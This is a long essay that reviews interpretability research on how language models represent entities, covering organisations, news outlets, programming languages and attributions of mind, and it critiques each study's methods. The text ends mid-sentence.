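Names of organisations and programs are more ambiguous than a word like "dog", which nearly always refers to the same kind of animal. "Apple" is a company and a fruit, and "Python" is a programming language and a snake. One organisation can also have several names, as IBM and International Business Machines do. Before asking which institutions a model places close together, one has to check that it places mentions of the same institution together, and apart from other things with the same name.

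Many of these names also end in the name of something else. The last token of "Bank of England" is probably "England", so the central bank's representation will resemble a country's unless the early layers combine that token with the words before it.

### Telling one Oxford from another

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, which came out before their work on hierarchies, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured how well five models keep named things apart. They used 164,516 sentences that mention 7,877 people, places, organisations and other named entities, with labels for what each name refers to. A model processing a name can't use the words that come after it, so they entered every sentence twice in a row and took the activation at the name's last token in the second copy. In "Apple fell two per cent. Apple fell two per cent", the activation at the second "Apple"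 can reflect the share price news in the first sentence.

They measured two kinds of difficulty. A name's *ambiguity* is the entropy of the things it refers to in the data:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of mentions that refer to the i-th thing. "Oxford" refers to the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency six times each. With natural logarithms, H is 1.20. "Ohio" refers to the state 198 times and the river 12 times, so H is only 0.22.

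*Variability* measures how different the names for one thing are. For two names, it is the minimum number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer name. Turning "IBM" into "International Business Machines" takes 28 insertions, and the full name has 31 characters, so the variability is 0.90. For more than two names, it is the average over all pairs.

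To score a model, Sakata and colleagues averaged the activations for each entity to get its centre, and then assigned every mention to the nearest centre. If C_e is the cluster of mentions nearest to the centre of entity *e*, and M_e is the set of mentions that really refer to *e*, then

$$\text{purity}=\frac{\max_k |C_e\cap M_k|}{|C_e|},\qquad \text{inverse purity}=\frac{|C_e\cap M_e|}{|M_e|}$$

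Purity is the share of a cluster's mentions that belong to its most common entity, and inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that end up in its own cluster. Suppose ten mentions of "Apple" mean the company and ten mean the fruit. Eight of the company mentions are nearest to the company's centre, while the other two and all the fruit mentions are nearest to the fruit's. The company's cluster contains only company mentions, so its purity is 1, but it contains only eight of the ten, so its inverse purity is 0.8. The F1 score is twice the product of purity and inverse purity divided by their sum, which is 0.89 here.

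The table shows the area under the curve of F1 scores as difficulty increases, using each model's best layer.

| Source of the numbers | Ambiguous names | Varying names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| FastText (one fixed vector per word) | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| One random list per name | 0.38 | 0.41 |
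| A new random list for every mention | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The 0.67 in the last row is surprising for random numbers, which contain no information about the entities. Sakata and colleagues call it a coincidence that results from giving each mention different numbers. This probably happens because each mention is included in its own entity's centre, which pulls that centre towards it. An ambiguous name has only a few possible centres, so this small pull is often enough to make the right one the closest. For ambiguous names, the larger models therefore score about 0.2 higher than random numbers, and GPT-2's lead is smaller.

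The problem is worse in high dimensions, where 4,096 random numbers per mention score 0.99 on the full data. Sakata and colleagues therefore reduced the models' vectors to 20 dimensions, where random numbers score 0.01 on the same data and Llama 2 7B scores 0.91. But they used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate the labelled entities, and they did not apply it to the random numbers, which they generated directly in 20 dimensions. They did apply it to FastText, which scored 0.85 on the full data, the same as GPT-2. Most names in the data are unambiguous, so a fixed vector per word already identifies most entities, and context matters mainly for the hard cases.

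In those cases, the scores rise mostly in the early layers. At the input to Llama 2 7B, every "Georgia" is represented by the same numbers, and the score for ambiguous names is 0.38, the same as for one random list per name. By layer 8 it is 0.87, and mentions of the country and the US state form separate groups. For varying names, the score rises from 0.29 at the input to 0.82 at layer 8, but falls back to 0.64 by the last layer, possibly because the later layers are computing the prediction of the next word. Comparing institutions at the last layer therefore means using activations that connect an institution's different names less well than those at layer 8.

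Very different names for the same entity remain a problem even at the best layer. The basketball team Saski Baskonia also appears as "Taugrés", and Llama 2 7B's F1 score for it was only 0.5. IBM and its full name are about as different by the same measure of name difference, but they are far more common, which may help.

### Does the model use the separation?

Sakata and colleagues tested this by patching. For example, they asked a model whether "X" refers to San Diego or San Francisco, and copied the activation of "San Diego" from a sentence containing that name to the position of "X" in the prompt. The wrong option was always the entity nearest to the right one. With activations from an early layer, Llama 2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time. Without the copied activation, it had no information about X and chose correctly about half the time.

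So the early activations contain information about an entity's identity that the rest of the network can use. It is less clear that separating entities better helps the model, because the correlation between an entity's F1 score and the model's accuracy on it was only about 0.18.

In a second experiment, Llama 2 7B completed sentences such as "[X] was founded in" for 20 organisations each known by similar names and 20 each known by very different names. The most common answer for an organisation made up 71% of the answers on average in the first group and 39% in the second. The model dated the "Red Crescent Society" to 1934 and the "Red Crescent" to 1919. Sakata and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to poorly separated activations, but they compared groups of names and did not change any activations. Organisations with very different names may also be more obscure or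 have had more mergers, either of which could make the model's answers inconsistent.

Sakata and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis to compare the distances between 100,000 mentions in each model. The distances in the two Llama 2 models, Llama 3 and Mistral resembled each other more closely than they resembled those in GPT-2, and all the language models resembled each other more than they resembled FastText. The researchers take this as evidence that larger models converge on the structure of the real world. But the larger models also learned from similar text, which would make them alike whether or not that text reflects the world. The reduction to 20 dimensions also used the same labels for every model, which could have made their distances more similar.

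### What should be close to Tesla, or to PostgreSQL?

A language model's groupings of animals can be compared with the evolutionary family tree, though models follow it only loosely. Companies have no common ancestry, and the nearest equivalent is an industry code, which officials assign according to what a company sells. Taxonomic and social categories are therefore nearly the same for companies.

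Tesla and PostgreSQL, a widely used free database program, are useful examples because the principles make different predictions for them.

| Principle | Near Tesla | Near PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Words that appear together | Elon Musk, SpaceX | Python, Docker |
| Industry, or type of program | Nissan, Ford | MySQL, SQLite |
| Country, or ownership | Coca-Cola and other American companies | Debian and other community-run projects |
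| Shared computation | a bakery that adjusts its output to its orders | a land registry, which stores records and refuses conflicting entries |

(The table leaves out the minds that people attribute to organisations, which would need a separate measure.)

The one observation to compare with the first column is that Nissan was the entity nearest to Tesla in the activations of Llama 2 13B. This fits grouping by industry better than grouping by country, since Nissan is Japanese, or a strong association with Elon Musk. Word co-occurrence could also explain it, because articles about electric cars mention both companies. The result is also consistent with grouping by shared computation, because two carmakers plan production in much the same way. A model that grouped entities by computation should also place the bakery fairly close to Tesla, but one nearest neighbour doesn't show whether Llama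 2 13B does. Sakata and colleagues mention the pair only to explain how they chose wrong answers for the patching test.

### Companies whose shares move together

*Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders* (Molinari, Shao and colleagues, 2024) makes a much larger comparison, in finance. It groups companies listed in the United States by the features that are active when a model processes their descriptions. The descriptions came from 27,888 annual reports filed with the US securities regulator between 1996 and 2020. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, with a sparse autoencoder that had been trained on the closely related Llama 3 8B.

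At layer 30 of 32, the autoencoder gives each token a list of 131,072 feature values. Molinari and colleagues summed these lists over the whole description so they could compare texts of different lengths. A feature that is active on many tokens, or strongly active on a few, gets a high total. They then compressed the totals to 4,000 numbers per company and calculated the cosine distance between companies in the same year.

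To turn distances into groups, they linked each year's companies by a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects them all with the smallest total distance. They then cut every link longer than a threshold. If five companies form a chain with links of length 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 cuts only the third link and leaves groups of three and two.

The yardstick was the stock market. If two companies are alike in ways that matter to investors, their share prices should tend to rise and fall together. For each group, Molinari and colleagues averaged the correlation between members' monthly returns, and then averaged over groups and years:

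| Grouping | Mean correlation of returns |
|---|---|
| Sparse features | 0.359 |
| Sparse features, threshold from the previous five years | 0.385 |
| Detailed industry codes | 0.231 |
| Broad industry divisions | 0.187 |
| PaLM text embeddings | 0.219 |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings | 0.219 |
| BERT embeddings | 0.198 |
| All companies together | 0.161 |

The first row uses the threshold that maximises the same correlation the table reports, which favours the method. The second row avoids this because each year's threshold depends only on earlier years. However, its data start in 2001 and include 2020, when the pandemic made most shares move together, so the improvement over the first row may be unrelated to the threshold.

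Group size is a bigger worry. Small groups of very similar companies tend to have higher correlations than large ones, and every group counts equally in the average. As Molinari and colleagues loosened the threshold, their result fell towards the 0.161 for all companies. The BERT comparison divided each year's companies into only ten groups of roughly 110 each. The researchers tuned the number of groups for the text embeddings, but used a different clustering method. Some of the gap between 0.22 and 0.36 could therefore come from the clustering. Applying the spanning tree to the embeddings would show how much.

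The groups were also tested in simulated trading. A trader who bets that the prices of two similar shares will move back together should do better if the shares really are similar. Performance was measured by the Sharpe ratio, which is return relative to risk. The first version of the sparse features reached 12.18, but the version with the fairer threshold reached 9.69, about the same as detailed industry codes (9.70) and less than PaLM (10.57). These figures assume that trading costs nothing.

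The groups probably reflect industry to some extent, because annual reports describe what companies make. They can't reveal much about country, since all the companies are listed in the United States. Returns are also an ambiguous measure of similarity. An airline's share price may fall when an oil producer's rises, although the two businesses have little in common. And small companies may move together only because investors buy and sell them as a group.

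Molinari and colleagues set each feature to zero and recalculated the distances in a group to find which features affected them most. In the median group, 5% of the features accounted for at least half of the total effect, or 1% in the version with the fairer threshold. Another model then wrote explanations of the features and used them to predict where the features would be active. For the features that mattered in the most groups, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 51% for random explanations. Many of the features therefore have a meaning that someone could state, but the paper does not list those meanings, so it does not show whether a typical group shares a product, a region or a type of customer.

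The experiment also provides little evidence about company names. If a report describes a firm that sells car insurance in Ohio, the features will reflect car insurance and Ohio even if the firm never appeared in the model's training data. A sentence about the weather that mentions "Tesla" contains no such description, so any information about the company would have to come from the model's training.

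### News outlets on a political scale

Work on news outlets comes closer to testing what a model associates with a name. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, began with politicians. They prompted three models to write a statement by each of the 552 members of the US Congress that sat from 2019 to 2021, counting the president. Apart from the politician's name, the prompts were identical. For every attention head, they fitted a linear probe that predicts how conservative the politician's voting record is, on a scale from −1 to 1. Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024 heads, and the final prediction averages over the 32 whose probes worked best:

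$$\hat y=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{h}\theta_h\cdot x_h$$

Here x_h is the output of head *h* and θ_h its probe's list of weights.

For politicians outside the training half of the data, the probes' predictions in Llama-2-7b-chat had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the voting scores, compared with about 0.15 for shuffled scores. Party explains much of the correlation. If Congress were split evenly between two parties whose scores don't overlap, a probe that separated the two parties but ordered the members within each at random would reach 0.75. The probes seem to capture some differences within parties as well.

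Kim and colleagues then applied the same probes, without further training, to 400 news outlets. The prompt asked for a statement from a US news source and began the answer with the outlet's name and "reported that", as in "Fox News reported that". They compared the probes' predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose analysts score articles together in groups of at least three, with members from the left, centre and right. The rank correlations were 0.80 for Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.76 for Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.72 for Vicuna-7b.

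This is the best evidence available here that organisations share a property with another kind of entity. A probe that had learned only which politicians belong to which party could not classify a television channel. Something about the activations for conservative politicians recurs for conservative outlets. The outlets vary in owner, format and audience, and the probe was not trained on any of these.

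The grouping could still come from co-occurrence, since conservative outlets and conservative politicians appear in many of the same articles and use many of the same phrases. The prompts also instruct the model to speak for the outlet, so the activations may reflect the kind of sentence that should come next. An activation for "Fox News" in a sentence about office rents might be much less political. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) compares word representations under liberal and conservative personas and finds that those consistent with the persona form only in the second half of the network.

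A steering experiment shows that the directions affect what the models write. Kim and colleagues added multiples of the probe weights to the most predictive heads while the models wrote about nine issues, such as immigration and gun control. Steering in the conservative direction made the text more conservative. When they steered 64 or more heads, the correlation between steering strength and the text's rated slant was 0.61 in Llama-2-7b-chat and just under 0.40 in the other two models. GPT-4o rated the slant, and its ratings on a sample had closely matched those of ten human raters. However, Kim and colleagues steered essays about issues and did not test whether moving an outlet along the direction changes what the model predicts about it.

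Two entities can be close along one direction without being similar overall. Fox News and a conservative senator can be close along the political direction and far apart in every other respect, while Fox News and CNN, both cable news channels, could well have a higher cosine similarity. The probes show that ideology is recoverable, but not how much of the overall distance between outlets it accounts for.

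A single left–right scale may also be too simple. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that one axis can mix up several political concepts, and they use several dimensions instead. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that American politics fits a single scale unusually well. Nourji (2026) has applied the method to the European Parliament to test whether the same attention heads are the most predictive there.

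Companies and news outlets are convenient to study because analysts already measure company shares and media slant for thousands of organisations. Courts and universities have no equally obvious measure. For example, a model might place a supreme court nearer to a parliament, because both are branches of the state, or nearer to a football referee, because both apply rules to disputes. Industry codes and political ratings would not help to determine which it does.

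### Which programming languages are alike?

The evidence on software concerns code. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu et al., 2025) studied CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B using 581 short pieces of code, each available in seven programming languages: C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python.

To measure how well two languages align, they averaged the activations over each piece of code, giving later tokens more weight, and calculated the cosine between every piece in one language and every piece in the other. If c_ij is the cosine between piece *i* in the first language and piece *j* in the second, the score is the share of pieces for which the true translation comes first:

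$$\text{alignment}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\Big(c_{ii}>\max_{j\neq i}\{c_{ij},c_{ji}\}\Big)$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A Java loop that adds up a list counts as aligned with its C# version if the two are closer to each other than either is to any unrelated piece of code in the other language.

Scores averaged about 0.9 shortly before the last layer. C# aligned best with the other languages overall, narrowly ahead of Java and the rest of the C family, while Python aligned less well. PHP and Python each matched JavaScript best.

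These results don't establish that the models group code by what it does. The pieces come from a website that uses the same variable names in every version, and usually the same comments. A model could match many translations by the names alone, and C# and Java would match especially well because their syntax is so similar. The measure also never compares two pieces in the same language, so it can't show whether a sorting routine in Java is closer to the same routine in Python or to a different routine in Java. That comparison would separate function from language. Repeating the test with the variables renamed and the comments removed would be a simple first step.

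Kargaran and colleagues also examined the models during code translation by applying the final step, which turns an activation into word scores, to activations from earlier layers. About halfway through the network, English words and keywords from several programming languages became probable before the correct token did. In one translation of a loop from Java to Rust, words such as "until" and "range", which are not keywords in either language, scored highly in the middle layers where Rust uses two dots. The models therefore seem to form a representation more general than either language, though words from C++ and C# may appear often partly because those languages have so many keywords to match.

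A third experiment looked for neurons specific to one language. The researchers recorded how often each neuron in the feed-forward blocks was active on text in English and in each of 11 programming and markup languages. A neuron active mostly on Rust, for example, may be specific to Rust. If it is, switching it off should make the model worse at Rust without affecting other languages. In Llama 3.1, switching off the candidate neurons had this selective effect for most languages, but much less so for C# and Java, whose neurons also matter to other languages. In CodeLlama, the effect was clear only for English.

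*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) likewise finds both language-specific and universal neurons, and reports that they reflect the "phylogenetic relationships" among programming languages. Programming languages have something like ancestry, since designers borrow from older ones. But as with dogs and wolves, related languages also look alike, and a model trained on their code could group them for that reason. JavaScript's good match with Python is harder to explain by ancestry, because JavaScript takes most of its syntax from the C family. The match could reflect a similarity in how the languages work, since both let a variable hold any type of value. However, this also removes type names from the code, which makes the text look more alike.

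### A program and its source code

None of this shows how a model represents PostgreSQL. PostgreSQL and Git, a program that tracks changes to files, are both written mostly in C, so a grouping by programming language would put a page of PostgreSQL's code close to a page of Git's. The name "PostgreSQL" in a sentence about databases is a different input and would probably be closer to "MySQL". The running program has to keep thousands of simultaneous changes from conflicting, but the model encounters it only through text about it.

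Activations for Python code can likewise align with those for JavaScript code regardless of how the model represents the word "Python", and a model could encode a lot about the language's history and users but write it poorly. The alignment scores and the language-specific neurons come entirely from code, so they provide no evidence about the names of programs, libraries or operating systems. There are not yet any results, even a single nearest neighbour, to compare with the right-hand column of predictions for PostgreSQL.

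Software libraries would be a good place to look for grouping by function, because their names appear in code as well as in prose. A program that uses a library loads it by name and then calls its functions. Two libraries that do the same job will often appear with similar calls, on similar data, even if no article mentions both. The text around a library's name therefore contains much more information about what the library does than the text around "Tesla" contains about how a carmaker plans its production. A model that tracks only co-occurrence could place such libraries together and seem to group them by function. Comparing how a model represents the same names in prose and in code would help to show where the similarity comes from.

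## Does a model arrange entities by the minds people credit them with?

People write that a bank wants to expand or that a database refuses a connection, though few think either can feel pain. Psychologists have studied how people attribute mental capacities by asking them to compare those of very different things. The answers can be drawn as a map, which researchers can compare with the distances between a language model's activations for the same things.

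### Experience and agency

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) provides the best-known map of the minds people credit entities with. Its 13 characters were a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a robot called Kismet, God, a dead woman and seven living humans. The living humans included a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. Most surveys covered one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or exercising self-control. Respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters, rating on a five-point scale which of the two had more of that capacity. 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

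Averaging the answers gives each character a score on each capacity. Gray and colleagues found that two dimensions, experience and agency, could reproduce 97% of the variation in these scores. If E_c and A_c are the positions of character *c*, in standard deviations from the average, its standardised score on capacity *k* is roughly

$$z_{ck}\approx \ell^{E}_k\,E_c+\ell^{A}_k\,A_c$$

The *loadings* ℓ measure how strongly a capacity depends on each dimension. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* lists loadings of 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency for hunger, and 0.18 and 0.97 for self-control. Suppose a character is one standard deviation above average on experience and one below average on agency. Its expected score is 0.97 − 0.15 = 0.82 for hunger and 0.18 − 0.97 = −0.79 for self-control. For thought, which has loadings of 0.68 and 0.73, its expected score is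 0.68 − 0.73 = −0.05, which is about average.

According to the summary of the results in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026), respondents gave God a lot of agency but little experience. They gave the robot moderate agency and little experience, and the dog a lot of experience but little agency.

Gray and colleagues report that experience accounts for 88% of the variation and agency for 8%. These figures seem to describe the dimensions before *rotation*, a step that redraws the axes to make them easier to interpret. After rotation, each accounts for about 48%, based on the published loadings. So before rotation, a single scale from little mind to a lot of mind explains most of the differences between characters. A language model with only this scale could match much of the human map without distinguishing feeling from planning.

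The distinction between agency and experience still matters for moral judgments. Views about which character most deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Views about which character it would be most painful to harm correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience.

Respondents also disagreed somewhat, which the averages don't show. For example, respondents who were more religious attributed more agency to God and less to the dog. But only 23 of 234 comparisons between groups were statistically significant, and about 12 would be expected by chance alone.

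### Body, heart and mind

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argue in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that experience and agency may describe how people compare beings but not how they think mental life is organised. In the 2007 surveys, each respondent compared many characters on one capacity. Weisman and colleagues instead asked each person about 40 capacities of a single character, or of two characters in one study. They mostly used a beetle and a robot, because people disagree about what these can do. They looked for capacities that people tend to grant or deny together.

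Four studies with more than 1,400 people all gave three groups:

- **Body** includes hunger, pain, fear and tiredness.
- **Heart** includes pride, embarrassment and guilt, but also self-restraint and telling right from wrong.
- **Mind** includes remembering, seeing, communicating and working towards a goal.

The heart group combines capacities from both of the older dimensions, since pride belongs to experience and self-restraint to agency.

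The two methods can disagree. Suppose everyone ranks people above dogs and dogs above robots, both for pain and for pride. The 2007 method would put pain and pride on the same dimension because the rankings match. But if many people who think a beetle can feel pain doubt that it can feel pride, the newer method would separate the two capacities.

Weisman and colleagues reproduced the two older dimensions, experience and agency, whenever they used the older method, even with their own 40 capacities, so the two accounts are compatible. Experience and agency are the better guide to how a model might arrange entities because they come from comparing entities. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) note in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* that psychologists have also proposed accounts with one dimension or five. A model that doesn't match experience and agency might still match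 one of these.

### Chatbots, robots and a corporation on the same map

The 2007 map has only one machine on it and no organisations. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 975 people in the United States about 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems. Each person rated 13 of the entities on scales from 0 to 100, and each entity was shown with a picture and a two-sentence description. Two questions measured agency (planning towards goals and self-control) and two measured experience (pain and pleasure).

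The AI systems were in a narrow region of the map. Their average agency scores ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. A rock scored 4 and an adult human 94. For experience, the AI systems ranged from 5 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 17 for Jennie, while an adult human scored 97. ChatGPT's experience score did not differ significantly from a rock's.

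People rated a corporation high on agency and low on experience. Ladak and colleagues point out that ratings of AI systems follow a similar but weaker pattern. People also rated AI systems lower on experience than any animal in the survey, including an ant.

These ratings predict similarities that other ways of grouping entities do not. People rate both a corporation and God high on agency and low on experience, but the two are different kinds of thing, have different social roles and presumably seldom appear in the same sentences. If a model placed them close together, kind, social role and co-occurrence would not explain it. The prediction combines two surveys that asked different questions, so a single survey covering both entities would be a better basis for it.

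The positions of AI systems may also change as people use them more. Banks and Li recruited passers-by in public places and asked them about AI in general before they talked with a chatbot. The average ratings were 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience on a scale from 1 to 7, so agency was still higher. But averages can hide large differences between people. Anthis and colleagues found that one in five American adults in 2023 believed some existing AI systems were sentient.

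### A language model answers the survey

Rachel Metzgar, a PhD candidate at Princeton University, repeated the 2007 survey with a language model. In *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, a set of unpublished, undated slides, Metzgar describes it as the fourth in a series of experiments. The earlier experiments examined how LLaMA-2-13B-Chat treats human and AI conversation partners. Metzgar labels the survey results "base model", presumably meaning LLaMA-2-13B without chat training.

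The model compared the same 13 characters on the same 18 capacities, and Metzgar extracted two factors from its answers. The first depended mainly on hunger, rage, joy, pride, embarrassment and emotion recognition. The second depended partly on planning, morality and self-control, but also on some capacities that belong to experience in the human data. Metzgar concludes that the model does not separate experience from agency as cleanly as people do.

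To compare the two maps as a whole, Metzgar fitted one to the other, much as Suresh and colleagues did with their maps of reptiles and tools. The *Procrustes disparity* is the mismatch that remains:

$$d=\min_{s,R}\lVert X-sYR\rVert^2$$

X and Y are the entities' positions on the two maps, centred and scaled to the same overall size, R is a rotation or reflection, and *s* is a scaling factor. The disparity ranges from 0 for a perfect fit to 1 for the worst possible fit. For example, if one map is a line with a rock at −1, a dog at 0 and a person at 1, and the other map swaps the dog and the person, the disparity is 0.75.

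The mismatch between the model's map and the human respondents' map was 0.70 (p = 0.035), so the best fit accounts for only about 30% of the variation. People's own maps of reptiles and tools shared at least 72% of their variation, although the two comparisons used very different items. A second measure, the RV coefficient, also runs from 0 to 1, but higher values mean a better match. It was 0.41 (p = 0.02). Both results suggest that the model's map resembles the respondents' map more than expected by chance, but the resemblance is weak.

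The individual factors show what the resemblance might consist of. The first two rows of this table give the rank correlations Metzgar reports, and the last row gives a comparison that uses no language model.

| Scale | Human experience | Human agency |
|---|---|---|
| Model's first factor | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| Model's second factor | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 1 for healthy people already born, 0 for everything else | 0.85 | 0.63 |

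The first factor has no detectable match with either human dimension, although most of its capacities belong to experience. The second factor's capacities seem closer to agency, but its order of entities fits the human experience dimension better, with a correlation of 0.72 that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). If the model had learned the human dimensions, we would expect each factor to match the dimension that shares its capacities.

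The last row suggests a simpler explanation, that the model's second factor could be little more than a distinction between healthy people and the rest. In the human scores that Metzgar lists, the baby, the girl, the woman, the man and the respondent score highest for experience. A scale that only separates these five from everything else therefore correlates with experience at 0.85, higher than the model's 0.72, and correlates less with agency. With 13 entities, it is hard to tell this distinction from a real scale of experience.

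### The human scores may be wrong

There is also a problem with the human side of the comparison. Metzgar lists positions for all 13 characters, including these:

| Character | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| God | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Dog | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Chimpanzee | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Baby | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Five-year-old girl | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Adult woman | 0.93 | 0.91 |

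In this list the robot has less agency than the dog and the chimpanzee. Ladak and colleagues, describing the same 2007 results, place the robot's agency between the chimpanzee's and the girl's. Gray and colleagues' method should also produce dimensions that are uncorrelated across the characters, but in Metzgar's full list they correlate at 0.75. The listed numbers are therefore probably not the published positions. If Metzgar used them to calculate the fit, the correct positions could improve or worsen it. The comparison with healthy people uses the same list, so its correlations would change too.

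Some of the characters may also mean something different to a model. "You" referred to the respondent in the human survey, but a model might take it to mean the reader or itself. A base model also has no training in answering questionnaires, so its answers may not reflect distinctions present in its activations. Laubrock found this kind of gap when base models judged whether statements were true.

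Metzgar also examined activations. She prompted the model with "Think about" followed by the entity, and recorded the activation at the last token, at the input and after each of the 40 layers. She then used representational similarity analysis to compare the cosine distances between entities with their distances on the human map. The layer-by-layer results appear only as charts, without numbers, so they can't support a claim about how strong the match is. It also matters whether the prompts described the entities, because the survey called the chimpanzee Toby and the dog Charlie, and "Think about Toby" would not tell a model that Toby is a chimpanzee.

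These results come from one family of models. Metzgar lists tests of other models as future work, and there seems to be no published replication on a newer one. In Goodfire's *stories in space*, the arrangement of six basic emotions in Llama 3.1 8B's activations resembles the arrangement people produce when they rate how pleasant and how energetic each emotion is. This makes it more plausible that activations could follow a psychological map, but arranging emotions is a different task from arranging entities such as robots and God.

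### Companies that intend but do not feel

More detailed studies of organisations support the idea that people attribute agency to them more readily than experience. Jenkins et al. (2014) found that people sometimes attribute a mental state to a group but not to any of its members. A company's position on the map therefore isn't just the average of its employees' positions.

In a 2008 study by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, people rated how natural it sounds to attribute various mental states to a company called Acme, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, describe the results and repeat the study with 51 students:

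| Acme... | Original | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| intends to release a new product | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| believes its profit margin will increase | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| has decided to adopt a marketing plan | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| is experiencing great joy | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| is experiencing an urge to advertise online | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| is feeling excruciating pain | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Ratings of single sentences vary a lot between the two studies, but in both, sentences about intentions and beliefs sounded more natural than sentences about feelings. Knobe and Prinz also found that people accepted "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" (6.1) much more readily than "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" (2.8). They concluded that people will attribute regret to a company but not the conscious feeling of regret.

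Sytsma and Machery object that people may only be thinking about what companies can do. A company can't smile, cry or wag its tail, and saying it feels joy may sound odd just because of that. They also asked about sentences describing behaviour. "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" scored 6.2 and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2, a gap about as large as the one between intentions and feelings. So the ratings don't show that people have a separate concept of consciousness that they withhold from companies.

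The sentences about regret also differ in more than the word "feeling", since only one mentions what Acme regrets. Some later studies with better-matched sentences did not find the difference between feelings and other mental states. The general pattern in the survey by Ladak and colleagues doesn't depend on this contrast, because they asked directly about pain, pleasure, planning and self-control.

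The model tests described so far add little about organisations, as none of Metzgar's 13 characters is one. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) is mainly about the effects of training, but it also uses questions about minds. Its sample prompts call for ratings from 0 to 10 of how conscious a robot or the ocean is and how far a cheetah experiences emotions, and none of them mentions a company.

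Testing a model on the Acme sentences would not be very informative, because companies often announce that they regret an inconvenience, and a model could assign "regrets" a high probability after a company's name just from which words appear together. A better test would follow Kim and colleagues, who fitted probes on politicians and then applied them to news outlets. One could use human ratings of people, animals and objects to fit one probe for agency and another for experience, then apply both to companies. If the model arranges entities as people do, companies should score high on agency and low on experience.

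### Opinions, geometry and use

A model might repeat people's opinions about minds, its activations might have the same geometry as the human map, and it might use this geometry when it produces text. These three claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

A model's survey answers are evidence of whether it can repeat people's opinions. It could learn to do so from ordinary statements about animals and machines, or from descriptions of the 2007 study, which psychologists have discussed widely. Metzgar's model only partly reproduced people's answers, but a newer model could easily do better without having a different geometry.

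Testing the geometry requires activations and a list of entities for which mind attribution disagrees with simpler groupings. For example, in Metzgar's list the man in a persistent vegetative state is almost at the same position as the fetus and far from the healthy man, whereas a model that groups entities by kind should put the two men together. The test should also control for whether each entity is human and whether it is alive, because both are related to how much mind people attribute to it. A set larger than 13 entities would help, and the 26 in the 2025 survey already have human ratings.

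Metzgar's steering experiments show that the distinction between human and AI conversation partners affects what a model writes, but they did not test whether a model uses the map of 13 entities. One could steer "bank" along a direction for experience and check whether "feels" or "suffers" becomes more likely than after steering along random directions. If the model separates experience from agency, "plans" and "decides" should stay about as likely as before. If "plans" and "decides" also became more likely, the direction would probably represent a general scale of how much mind something has, like the one that accounts for most of the variation in the human survey.

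## Does a model group other machines with itself?

A language model asked to judge how much of a mind a machine has is itself a machine, unlike a person asked the same question. It could rate chatbots as it rates itself or as it rates any other machine.

The word "itself" is ambiguous here, and researchers have used several stand-ins for it: a model's answers to questions about "you", the helpful Assistant character that developers train it to play, the messages assigned to it in a conversation, and other copies of the same network. A model might treat a chatbot as similar to one of these but not to another.

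Chatbots alone are also a poor test of whether a model groups itself with other machines. They are software like the model, they have the same social role, and many of them compute in the same way, so nearly every principle of grouping places them close to it. Comparing a television with a mountain is more informative, because a model that grouped itself with machines in general should treat the television as closer to itself than the mountain is.

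### Minds rated from 0 to 10

*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, the July 2026 paper whose questions about robots, cheetahs and the ocean were discussed earlier, makes the most direct comparison. It tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, which are small, open models trained as assistants. The models rated from 0 to 10 how far various things have minds, answering questions such as whether a television set experiences emotions and whether the wind has intentions. Five more questions asked the model whether it is conscious, sentient, an agent or a person, and whether it has a soul. The researchers asked each model every question 100 times.

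They then steered the models along a direction for claiming to be conscious. They took 2,472 examples in which an AI either affirms or denies its own consciousness, averaged the activations for each group, and computed

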